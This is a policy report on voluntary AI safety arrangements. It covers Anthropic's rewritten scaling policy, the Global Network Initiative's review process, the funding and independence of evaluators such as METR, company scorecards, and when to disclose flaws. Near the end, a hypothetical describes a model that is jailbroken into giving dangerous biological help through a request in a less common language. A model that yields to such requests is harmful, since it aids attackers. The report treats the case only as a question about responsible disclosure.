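Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. If one careful developer stopped while its rivals continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

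The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ greatly. For models that could help experts create weapons far deadlier than COVID-19, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal the model. That would probably require security able to stop most operations by leading state hackers. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of the model, and to send policymakers recommendations on detecting such threats.

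Anthropic replaced the old pledge with a promise to publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress against them. It describes these as public goals and "not hard commitments", though it says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it has failed to reach it. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and aims to have outsiders review these reports.

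The policy also includes commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic will aim to follow its recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. A consortium could help by checking what each developer is doing. If every developer makes the same conditional promise and nobody checks, none of them is ever obliged to act on it.

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee giving his own views, defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. People who thought the company had bound itself permanently were mistaken. This is a good answer to the charge of deception, but it also supports the critics' main point that a company can revise its voluntary promises.

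In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments and would now rely on arguments that it found reasonable itself, but he thought it better to break a commitment openly than to do so silently later. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, also preferred honesty to promises that Anthropic would not keep in practice (*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). It worried, however, that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Eleven other companies had adopted similar policies since 2023, so Anthropic's fear that competitors would not hold back could help to bring that about.

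Anthropic keeps an unusually good record of its changes. Its log goes back to 2023, links to every version, and for several smaller updates links to a marked-up copy showing which words changed. The log includes some uncomfortable entries, such as a May 2025 amendment that narrowed the range of insiders its security standard had to guard against. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. Version 3.0, the biggest change, has no marked-up copy. One would probably be unreadable, but a table could clearly show each old promise beside its replacement.

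The later changes went in different directions. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the company's choice of reviewer. In May it revised its threshold for the deadlier class of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, the fifth version in less than five months. An evaluator who spent a few months studying whether Anthropic followed its policy would need to specify which version they were using.

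No outside body was responsible for questioning the February rewrite. At the Seoul summit in 2024, Anthropic had joined a pledge not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. Anthropic can argue that it still complies because it sets those thresholds itself, but the pledge created no forum where another signatory could ask it to make that argument. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) requires members to publish their safety policies, but its membership criteria do not require them to ask one another before changing those policies.

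### The Global Network Initiative

Internet companies and human rights groups have tried a more formal review. In the mid-2000s, US legislators criticised Yahoo, Google and Microsoft for helping the Chinese government censor or identify its critics. Yahoo had handed over information that helped China imprison the journalist Shi Tao. In 2008 the three companies founded the Global Network Initiative (GNI) with human rights groups, academics and investors. Its members promise to protect users' privacy and freedom of expression when governments demand data or censorship.

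GNI cannot order a company to refuse a government's demand. Instead, it reviews how each company handles such demands, usually every two or three years:

1. The company chooses an assessor from a list that GNI's board has approved, and pays for the work.
2. The assessor studies the company's procedures, interviews staff and examines how the company dealt with particular government requests.
3. The assessor reports to GNI's board in confidence, and the board can question the company. Companies hold about half the seats. Human rights groups, academics and investors hold most of the others.
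4. The board votes on whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow GNI's principles, with improvement over time.
5. GNI publishes the result for each company, along with a general account of what the assessors found and descriptions of some cases. The full reports stay private.

This process meets most of Bovens's criteria for accountability. The company must explain itself to people who are not its competitors, and they can ask questions and reach a judgement that names the company. An executive who expects those questions in two years has a reason to keep records of difficult decisions now.

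The verdicts themselves are less impressive. GNI's board judged three companies in its first full round, five in the second and 11 in the third, whose results it published in 2020, and all 19 verdicts were favourable. The companies may have deserved them, since those that join GNI have already accepted its principles. But "good-faith efforts" is a lenient standard, and readers cannot tell how easily a company met it without seeing the assessors' reports.

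The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had belonged to GNI since its early days, resigned in October 2013. A few months earlier, Edward Snowden had revealed how extensively US intelligence agencies collected data from internet companies. US law prevented the companies from discussing many of the government's demands, even with an assessor. EFF acknowledged that the companies wanted permission to be more open, but it no longer felt able to endorse GNI's work because it doubted that any audit, however independent, could uncover what governments made companies do in secret.

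When the Global Network Initiative (GNI) published its first full assessments in January 2014, it disclosed that secrecy laws had limited them. GNI could not have fixed this by choosing better assessors. An AI consortium could face the same difficulty if a member did classified work for a government, since the law might forbid the member to show that work to a reviewer. The reviewer could still state which parts of the company it had not seen.

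When EFF left GNI, it gave its reasons in a public letter. Outsiders learned about a weakness they could not have learned about from GNI's verdicts alone, but GNI lost one of its most sceptical members.

GNI also had to revise its own principles and guidelines in 2017, the year seven telecommunications companies joined. A telephone company often needs a licence from the government whose demands it is supposed to question, and it has engineers and equipment in the country, so it cannot refuse them as easily as a website based abroad can.

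### The parts of a sound review

These cases suggest six things that a consortium without formal authority should settle before it needs them:

- It should fix a date for reviewing its rules. GNI's companies know roughly when their next assessment will come, whereas Anthropic and NIST changed their terms when it suited them. An emergency may justify an earlier change, but the rules should remain in force if the review finishes late.
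- It should name the reviewer. Members can then complain to someone in particular if the review never happens. The reviewer should not depend on the members it may criticise, a condition that GNI meets only partly because companies choose and pay their assessors.
- Members and outsiders should see proposed changes in advance and have time to comment. NIST already does this with its draft guidance.
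- The consortium should publish every version of its rules and mark what changed, as Anthropic does for its smaller updates. It should also give the reason for each change, so that readers can tell a correction from a retreat.
- Members that disagree should be able to put their objections on record without resigning. EFF had to leave to make its point.
- There should be a rule for a member that refuses the new terms. NIST's members received an amendment without any public explanation of what refusal would mean.

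No case has all six. Anthropic has the best record of changes but makes them alone, and GNI has the best questioning but keeps most of the evidence private. With all six, members could still weaken their rules, but the change would be slower and easier to see, and critics could respond before it took effect.

### The three arrangements against the list

In the following table, "not public" means that no published document settles the point. The organisation may well have a private rule.

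| | FMF | NIST AI Consortium | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews members' conduct | Not public | NIST, for the shared research | Each company's internal team, outside auditor and board committee |
| Fixed date for reviewing the rules | Not public | Not public | Not public; the deadlines cover only the companies' first steps |
| Named reviewer of the rules | Not public, though a board of members' representatives oversees the FMF | NIST itself | Not public |
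| Notice and comment | Comments on its jailbreak scale; for membership rules, not public | A notice, with no request for comments in its summary | Not public |
| Record of changes | Not public | Notices from 2023 and 2026; the full contract amendment is not public | The original text is public; no amendment is known |
| Recorded dissent | Not public | Not public, and members' statements are restricted | Not public |
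| A member that refuses new terms | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The White House Accord does best on reviewing conduct, because it assigns the job to particular people inside and outside each company. But each of these reviewers looks at only one company. None is assigned to check whether the accord itself still covers the right dangers, or whether the six companies have interpreted it differently. The committee President Trump suggested could do this if he gave it the task.

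The FMF's column is the emptiest, but outsiders can learn a little more from its tax returns. US law requires non-profits of its kind to make their annual returns public, and those filing the full return must report whether they have made significant changes to their governing documents. A reader could therefore find out that the FMF had changed its bylaws, but probably not which members had opposed the change.

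NIST has the most formal public record of the three, but even that record is limited. Anyone can compare the 2023 and 2026 notices and see that the purpose changed, but not what the members thought.

The last row is blank for all three, and this gap could matter most when a consortium tries to tighten its rules. If four of the five developers want to extend biological testing from 30 days to 60, the fifth might refuse. The group could expel it, but would lose what influence it had over the developer that most needs it. Dropping the proposal would let the least willing member control the rules.

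Treaties usually offer a third option, in which an amendment binds only the states that accept it and the others remain bound by the old text. A consortium could do the same and publish which version each member had accepted. The fifth developer would still have to test for 30 days, and its customers could see that its four competitors had promised 60.

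## What collaboration costs and who pays

A developer that refuses to extend its biological testing from 30 days to 60 may doubt that the extra month makes anyone safer, or may not want to pay for it. The other members can't tell which without knowing what the month would cost. The membership fee is usually the easiest cost to find but is often one of the smallest.

### The costs of taking part

| Cost | How to measure it | What is published |
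|---|---|---|
| Fees | What each member pays in a year | Totals for the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), but not each company's share |
| Staff time | Hours worked, multiplied by the cost of an hour | Almost nothing |
| Computing | What a customer would pay for the same use | A few figures from evaluators |
| Secure access | Equipment, rooms, and the staff who set up accounts and escort visitors | Nothing |
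| Legal review | Outside lawyers' bills and in-house lawyers' hours | The FMF's own bills, but not its members' |
| Delayed release | Profit lost for good, leaving out sales that only arrive later | Nothing |
| Risk of disclosing secrets | The chance of a leak, multiplied by the damage it would do | A few incidents, without a price |

Delaying a release can cost a developer more than all the other costs of collaboration combined. Suppose a model would earn $10 million a week and an extra test holds it back for two weeks. If every customer waits, the developer loses at most $20 million. If a tenth of them sign with a rival for a year, it loses roughly another $50 million. The developer might therefore willingly pay $2 million for the test but still argue hard over the release date. It also has a reason to exaggerate its expected losses, because nobody outside the company can check its sales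 forecast.

The risk of disclosing secrets is the hardest cost to estimate. If an evaluator had a 1 per cent chance of leaking something worth $200 million, the expected loss would be $2 million, but nobody knows whether 1 per cent is right. Evaluators can at least report their security incidents. METR's *Updates* disclosed two from 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public AI models in the first and probed METR's public-facing systems in the second. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information.

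Knowing the cost is only useful if members also know what they got for it. In 2023, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, advised collaborating agencies to agree on the outcomes they want, decide how they will supply staff and money, and track their progress. In a 1996 article, Eugene Bardach and Cara Lesser asked what local groups of social-service agencies should be accountable for, and to whom. They put more weight on results for clients than on compliance with each funder's rules.

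A consortium could follow this advice by calculating the cost of each repair. If it spends $3 million a year, including its members' staff time, and they fix 30 serious flaws that they would otherwise have missed, each repair costs $100,000. The members could then ask whether they would find more flaws by spending the money another way. It is difficult to estimate which flaws they would have found anyway. Congress can also demand that federal agencies report their costs and results, whereas a voluntary consortium reports them only if its members agree.

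### The money that outsiders can trace

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts its revenue at $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The 2025 figure averages $500,000 for each of the Forum's six members that year. The Forum does not publish its fee, so some members may pay more than others. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, $500,000 is only 0.005 per cent of that revenue, but the Forum would lose a sixth of its income if a member paying that amount left. Members therefore have much more leverage when they threaten to stop paying than the Forum has when it threatens to expel them.

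The FMF spent about $1.03 million in the year to June 2024, according to its tax return as reproduced by Siviq. This included roughly $400,000 on pay and $202,278 on outside lawyers. The FMF saved nearly half its income, which is sensible for an organisation that had hired its first employee only that March. Each director from a member company worked an estimated one hour a week for the FMF. The return doesn't include the hours that the companies' engineers and lawyers spent in working groups, which probably cost much more.

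A secretariat of that size can run meetings and write reports but could not carry out inspections like INPO's. Anyone who wants the FMF to police its members would have to persuade them to pay several times as much.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors contributed about $12 million to the AI Safety Fund, a separate fund for outside researchers. According to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research that any developer's safety team can use. The FMF reports that the fund has allocated more than $10 million in total, but does not report how much each company gave.

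NIST's consortium mostly asks for in-kind contributions. VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium* reported that members of the original group had to pay $1,000 a year. NIST mentions no fee in its July 2026 answers to questions about joining, so it is unclear whether members still pay one. Nobody publishes what the in-kind contributions are worth, so it is impossible to tell whether a large developer gives more than a university laboratory.

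Funding for outside evaluation has grown quickly, as METR's accounts show. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, about half of it on pay, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, which draws on tax filings. METR estimated in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main areas of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026, it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

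The 2024 figure is one year's contributions, while donors may pay a commitment over several years, so METR's annual income has not necessarily grown fivefold. Money may also no longer be METR's main constraint. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* relays a complaint from METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, that it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising. AI companies want to hire the same people.

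### Why a cheaper evaluation can still fall apart

Suppose six developers each buy an evaluation of biological risk for $2 million. They could instead share one evaluation that costs $3 million and covers all their models, so each would pay $0.5 million. Each would also spend $0.5 million on coordination, such as agreeing on the method and giving the evaluator secure access. Each developer would then spend $1 million in total, half of what it spends alone.

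Then one developer leaves. The evaluation still costs $3 million, because most of the money goes into designing the method. The five remaining members each pay $1.1 million, with $0.6 million going to the evaluation and $0.5 million to coordination. The consortium publishes the method so that outsiders can check it, and the developer that left can read it too. If that developer can test its own model for $0.4 million, leaving has saved it $0.6 million.

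Economists call this free-riding, because the developer benefits from work that others paid for. The remaining five can do the same calculation. The cost per member would rise to $1.25 million with four members, $1.5 million with three and $2 million with two, when sharing would save nothing. The group could collapse well before then, since a member that expects the others to continue will compare its share with the $0.4 million cost of copying their method. If all six wait for someone else to pay, no one will develop the method.

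Keeping the method secret would stop the free-riding, but outsiders could no longer judge whether the test was any good. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) suggests a better remedy, giving contributors something that others cannot have. The consortium could publish the method and reserve the evaluator's help and signed report for paying members. The FMF's requirement that members support it financially for at least three years also helps, because it stops a company from joining for the benefits and leaving before it has to pay.

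Free-riding does less harm in a safety consortium than in many other settings. The consortium should want outsiders to copy a good test, and a developer that leaves but keeps using the test is still testing its model. The danger is that nobody will pay to update the test, or that the developer will only claim to have used it.

Donors have already paid for something close to a shared evaluation. METR's first Frontier Risk Report covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report March* (2026). The four companies supplied access and private information, but METR does not take their money, so its donors bore most of the cost. The developers were arguably free-riding on the donors, though the donors may consider METR's independence worth the expense.

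Governments have also tried to avoid paying for the same test twice. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported in February 2025 that developers could have Scale AI, a company that sells training data, test a model once and then share the results with safety institutes around the world. Four months later Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI and hired its chief executive. A rival using the service would then have been sending its model to a company partly owned by a competitor. Sharing an evaluator saves money, but if one member buys a large stake in it, the others have to find a new one.

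### How payment affects independence

The best evidence that auditors go easy on the companies that pay them comes from an experiment by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many of those auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it.

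For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the result does not show how much the payment alone mattered. The plants also answered to a state regulator that could punish them. Still, the experiment shows that the usual arrangement can produce false reports and that a different one can prevent many of them.

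Funding can also come with a contract that limits what an evaluator may disclose. Epoch AI, a research non-profit, released a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch did not disclose this until December, when OpenAI announced a high score on the test, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. Epoch said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and admitted that it should have negotiated harder. The score may have been genuine, but readers had lacked a fact they needed to judge it.

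Some developers now accept that evaluators should not depend on them financially. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic expected evaluators not to hold its shares or receive its funding. But Anthropic was also paying Accenture as an embedded evaluator, so it does not seem to apply the funding condition to all evaluators.

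| Who pays | Main advantage | Main risk to independence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, through a direct fee | The company that causes the cost bears it | The evaluator may soften its findings to win the next contract |
| Philanthropic donors | The developer cannot cut the evaluator's income | Donors may have their own interests, or lose interest |
| All developers, through a pooled levy | No single company chooses or pays its evaluator | The companies may control the pool together, or stop paying |
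| Taxpayers | The evaluator needs no money from industry | A government may change its priorities |

METR relies on the second arrangement. It does not accept money from AI companies, or donations made by or at the direction of people who work at frontier developers. This is stricter than the rule Barnes once described in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, which allowed donations from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of METR's funding. METR still uses a significant amount of free computing from the companies it assesses. Donors can pay for computing too. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, donors gave Epoch $600,000 for computing in July 2026.

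Philanthropic funding can still connect an evaluator to the industry. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, donated to the AI Safety Fund. He is also the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR. There is no sign that he has influenced METR's findings, but an evaluator should disclose its donors' investments as well as their names. Philanthropic funding can also come mostly from a few donors. Epoch AI lists a single grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, and an evaluator that loses a donor of that size may have to lay off staff.

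### A shared fund for assessors

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. The suggested contribution was 0.05 per cent of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI. The largest companies were spending between $19 billion and $100 billion, so each would owe roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large US companies pay their financial auditors. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society.

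The proposal also addresses ways of influencing assessors other than through fees. The fund would set minimum qualifications, rotate any assessor that worked with only one company, give assessors a protected way to report interference, and penalise companies that retaliated. Koivula and Tlaie thought the FMF could provide the initial funding by expanding its AI Safety Fund. One company's smallest contribution, $10 million, would be more than three times the FMF's total revenue for 2025.

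Capital spending is an awkward basis for the levy. Google builds its own data centres, while Anthropic has rented much of its computing, so two companies could train equally dangerous models and owe very different amounts. The fund could instead base the levy on the computing each company uses to train and run its models, but companies would then have to disclose how much they use.

Koivula and Tlaie cited the original management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent because an outside non-profit, the Meridian Institute, ran it. But Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the FMF, the companies' own association, took over the fund, which pays for research into the dangers of their models. The FMF may run it fairly, but the takeover shows that a fund needs a plan for replacing its independent manager.

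Under a voluntary levy, no company could punish a particular assessor by cancelling its contract, but a company that disliked a report could still refuse to pay the levy the following year. Paying several years in advance would weaken this threat, and a law requiring payment could remove it. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a body to oversee company auditors and required listed companies to fund it, with larger companies paying more. But that levy funds only the overseer, and companies still pay their own auditors.

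Taxpayers already pay for some evaluation. The British government gave the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023. METR receives some money from the institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office. But Founders Pledge, which advises donors, argues that the European office lacks the capacity to enforce the safety standards it is responsible for. A $500,000 grant therefore pays FAR.AI to develop tests of manipulation for an EU consortium.

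It would be too simple to rank the four arrangements by independence alone, because each also has to produce enough money.

### Whether small members can afford a voice

The $1,000 fee that VentureBeat reported would exclude very few organisations from NIST's consortium, but the staff time might exclude many. For example, a consumer group with six employees and a budget of $600,000 would spend about $20,000 a year, or 20 times the fee, to have one employee work on a task group one day a week. It would also have to pay a lawyer to read the research agreement. A large developer can send a specialist to each of the six task groups, while the consumer group would have to choose one and might miss important decisions made in the others.

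NIST cannot pay members under the agreement, but it could make separate grants, or hold fewer meetings and accept more written comments. Written comments cost little, but a group that only sends comments won't hear engineers explain why they rejected its comments.

Civil society groups cannot join the FMF because members must develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. A small developer might qualify, but the average contribution of $500,000 would be 1 per cent of annual revenue for a company earning $50 million. Charging members in proportion to their revenue would help small developers, but the largest companies might then expect more influence.

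The European Union funds organisations to represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses when European bodies write technical standards. These organisations can attend meetings and argue over drafts, but they have less power than the human rights groups on the Global Network Initiative's board, because national standards bodies cast the deciding votes.

Paying ten groups like the consumer group to spend a day a week on a consortium's work would cost about $200,000 a year, slightly less than the FMF spent on outside lawyers in its first year. If the developers paid, the groups might hesitate to criticise them, as a paid evaluator might. The consortium could reduce that risk by promising each group several years of funding that members cannot cut.

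## What the public is told and whether it can check

A consumer group that can't afford to attend a consortium's meetings has to rely on what the consortium publishes, and so do customers, journalists and legislators. Suppose the five developers that agreed to test new models for biological risk publish an annual report. It might contain:

- Activity: the developers held 11 meetings and published four papers.
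- Compliance: they released nine models and tested eight of them before release. The fifth developer tested the other one 12 days late.
- Results: testers got dangerous biological help from the developers' models in 6 per cent of attempts, down from 20 per cent a year earlier on the same test.

The activity figures cannot show whether the developers kept their promise, because the developers could have held all 11 meetings without testing any models. A customer who read the compliance figures would know to ask the fifth developer about the 12 days. The results matter too, because all five developers might keep their promise without making anyone safer.

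Results are the hardest to report because serious accidents are rare. If each of six developers had a 10 per cent chance of a serious accident every year, independently of the others, about 53 per cent of years (0.9^6) would still pass without one, so a year without an accident is weak evidence of safety. Counts of flaws are also ambiguous. If members report 60 jailbreaks after reporting 20 the year before, their models may have become weaker, or the members may have searched harder or become more candid. A consortium can avoid some of this ambiguity by repeating the same test every year.

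### The Frontier Model Forum's reports

The Frontier Model Forum's (FMF) annual report for 2024–2025 mainly describes its activities, including 13 issue briefs and technical reports, regular meetings of biosafety experts, an event at the Paris summit and two rounds of research grants. It also names the six board members, so outsiders know whom to contact. But four of the six have "policy" or "affairs" in their job titles, and most of the board would probably not be in a position to notice a skipped test.

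The report contains much less about compliance. The FMF repeated that members must have a track record of safety but did not explain how any member had met that condition during the year.

The Frontier Model Forum's claim that information sharing has made its members safer is about results. But its progress update doesn't describe a single case, not even an old flaw that everyone has since repaired. The claim would be true whether members had fixed three flaws or 300.

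The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has shown that it can describe sensitive material safely. One grant from the AI Safety Fund paid for a set of test prompts about biological attacks with bacteria. Without revealing any dangerous prompts, the FMF disclosed that the set has about 1,000 prompts, what they are for, and that the data will be released only after a review of whether publishing it could help an attacker. The FMF could similarly describe the flaws its members report to each other. It may yet do so, since it said in May 2026 that it aimed to publish more lessons from the sharing channel.

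### What NIST publishes about its consortium

NIST (2024) published the names of the consortium's first members and marked which memberships were provisional. An outsider can therefore ask any member what it has contributed, but the members may not be free to answer because their contract now limits what they say about the consortium. On social media, they can repost announcements only if NIST made them.

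Members met in person for the first time in December 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, they gave presentations on chemical and biological risks, safeguards against misuse, and a voluntary template for sharing information about how organisations manage the risks of generative AI. NIST's account doesn't identify which members did the work or what changed because of it.

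NIST also publishes documents that anyone can use. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), NIST's first zero draft, has templates for describing datasets and models to the public. If developers adopted the templates, outsiders could compare their models more easily.

NIST is not known to publish anything similar about the consortium itself. A research consortium has fewer promises to report on than a safety pledge, but its members do agree to contribute resources. NIST could publish a yearly table of who contributed what. It could also report how many developers had used a test from the consortium and how many had changed a model because of it.

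### The OECD's 39 questions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, collects reports directly from companies. In 2023 the G7 governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to describe how they follow the code by answering 39 questions, and the OECD publishes their answers. It received 25 reports in the first round, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

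*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 of these reports and drew on a survey of the AI community and interviews with people who had designed or used the scheme. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, one concentrated on particular models, and ten combined the two, so readers had trouble comparing the reports. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. They described safety tests but rarely gave figures such as error rates. Instead of answering in the report, some companies linked to their own web pages, which they can later edit or delete.

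Part of the problem was that many questions asked, in effect, whether an organisation did something, so a company that tested one model in ten could truthfully answer that it tested its models. If the OECD asked how many models the company had released that year and how many of those it had tested before release, it would get a compliance figure.

The OECD doesn't endorse or certify the companies it lists, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. Bogen and colleagues want each report to disclose whether an independent auditor checked any part of it and, if so, who, when, and what they found. They also suggest that the reports include more figures and be easier to compare.

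Companies may resist being compared. When researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participating organisations and consulted others, they met objections to their proposal to score the reports. The scheme can still be useful without scores. Bogen and colleagues found that filling in a report can help a company notice gaps and clarify who is responsible for what. Even if outsiders cannot check the answers, the company can learn from writing them, and Bovens counted learning among the purposes of accountability.

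### Scoring 16 companies on their 2023 promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked the promises that 16 companies had made to the Biden White House. The companies had made eight commitments:

- to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find weaknesses
- to share information about risks with governments and other companies
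- to protect the weights of unreleased models from theft
- to reward outsiders who report flaws
- to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- to support research on risks to society
- to use AI on problems such as disease and climate change, and to help the public understand it

These commitments were often too vague to check, so the researchers used phrases from the text to write 30 yes-or-no questions. For each of the 480 combinations of company and question, they looked for evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point if that evidence was good enough. Two researchers scored every combination separately and agreed on 75.6 per cent of them. All the authors then discussed the rest. The commitments' vague wording was a major cause of the disagreements.

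The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (76.7), Microsoft (73.3), and Amazon and Meta (66.7 each). Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, came last with 13.3 per cent.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and none earned all three points. The study gives the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. Only the lower figure fits the other numbers, because even if the remaining five companies had each earned two points, the average would have been 20.8 per cent.

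A company's overall score can hide a failure like this. Protecting model weights accounts for only three of the 30 points, so a company that did nothing about it could still score 90 per cent. Meta got 66.7 per cent overall with no points for protecting weights. Companies could also earn points for labelling AI-generated sound and images by not making any, which helped give that commitment the highest average, 92.2 per cent.

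Two of the questions distinguish joining a consortium from using it to share information about risks. All 16 companies earned a point for belonging to a forum for sharing information, because all were members of NIST's consortium. But the researchers could not tell whether members shared information about risks there. Only seven companies earned the point for sharing such information, mostly because they belonged to the FMF.

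The six FMF members had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4 per cent compared with 40.7 per cent for the other ten companies. The FMF may have helped them, since it publishes advice on putting safety policies into practice. However, it admits only companies that publish such policies, and the study counted only published evidence, so members would probably have scored well even if joining had changed nothing.

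The study's main limitation is that it scored companies on what they disclosed, though only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company could score zero for excellent security it hadn't described, or earn a point for a written policy its staff ignored. The researchers acknowledged that companies may have good reasons to keep security details secret, but at least one company had published enough to earn each of the three points for protecting model weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

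Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish what they did about each commitment, for example six months after making it. For the signatories of the White House Accord, that date would be 29 March 2027, after all the deadlines announced in December have passed.

### What newer scorecards add

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement as well as disclosure. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies in six areas. The experts used public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

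An expert can judge the quality of a safety policy, whereas a yes-or-no question may only establish that the policy exists. The institute found that companies had published fuller policies, but some still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides. The index also covers companies that never made the 2023 commitments, including the three that failed.

The institute repeats the exercise about twice a year, so it can also detect when companies go back on their promises. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain limits. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this suggested that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

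Small changes in the grades mean little. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to C in July, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28, and a C+ requires 2.3. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is more significant, although the institute added two indicators between the two assessments. The institute also keeps the seven experts' individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the experts agreed.

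*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual study of how much AI developers disclose, found that transparency had deteriorated since 2024. It too added new questions and companies, which could account for part of any change in the average score.

Customers can use all three scorecards to see which company to question, but the scores still depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal. None of the scorers could check those disclosures against a company's test logs.

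### Why a consortium might keep its findings secret

Publishing a weakness before the developer has fixed it can help attackers. If a consortium reports that one member's model gives dangerous biological help when asked in Finnish, an attacker could immediately try the same request on every member's model. Even a vaguer warning that safeguards are weak in less common languages would show attackers where to look.

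Members may also stop sharing if they expect what they share to be published, as the FMF argues. A company that finds 20 flaws in a year might tell its competitors about all 20 in confidence, but only five if the consortium planned to publish them under the company's name, so the competitors would miss 15 warnings. Publication would do more good than harm only if public pressure prevented more harm than those warnings would have, and nobody has measured whether it would.

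The FMF warns that companies will produce unreliable reports if they have to send them before they have had time to find an incident's cause. Outsiders might then blame the wrong part of the system, much as Greenpeace's inflated estimate of the oil on Brent Spar misled the public about Shell.

These reasons justify withholding some details, but not everything. Publishing that the fifth developer finished its test 12 days late would mostly embarrass the developer and would help an attacker very little. The security argument is therefore weakest for information about compliance, which is also where outsiders most need to know which company is involved. Some companies would still share less if the consortium published their missed deadlines, but it could keep the warnings they volunteer confidential while publishing whether they kept their promises.

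### Three ways to publish more safely

A consortium can disclose that a problem exists before it releases the technical details. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to repair a flaw. If the maker does so in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details. In 2025 it also began announcing the affected product and the repair deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw to the maker. This lets the public track the deadline without learning how to exploit the flaw.

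Delaying publication until a flaw is fixed works less well for some AI models. A developer may block one version of a jailbreak while a slightly different version still works, and it can't repair copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. The consortium could set a default date for publication and ask an outside reviewer to approve any extension.

Another option is to publish totals without names. NASA has run a similar system for aviation since 1976. It collects confidential safety reports from pilots and others, removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports in a searchable public database. NASA does not regulate airlines or license pilots, so people can more easily trust it with their mistakes.

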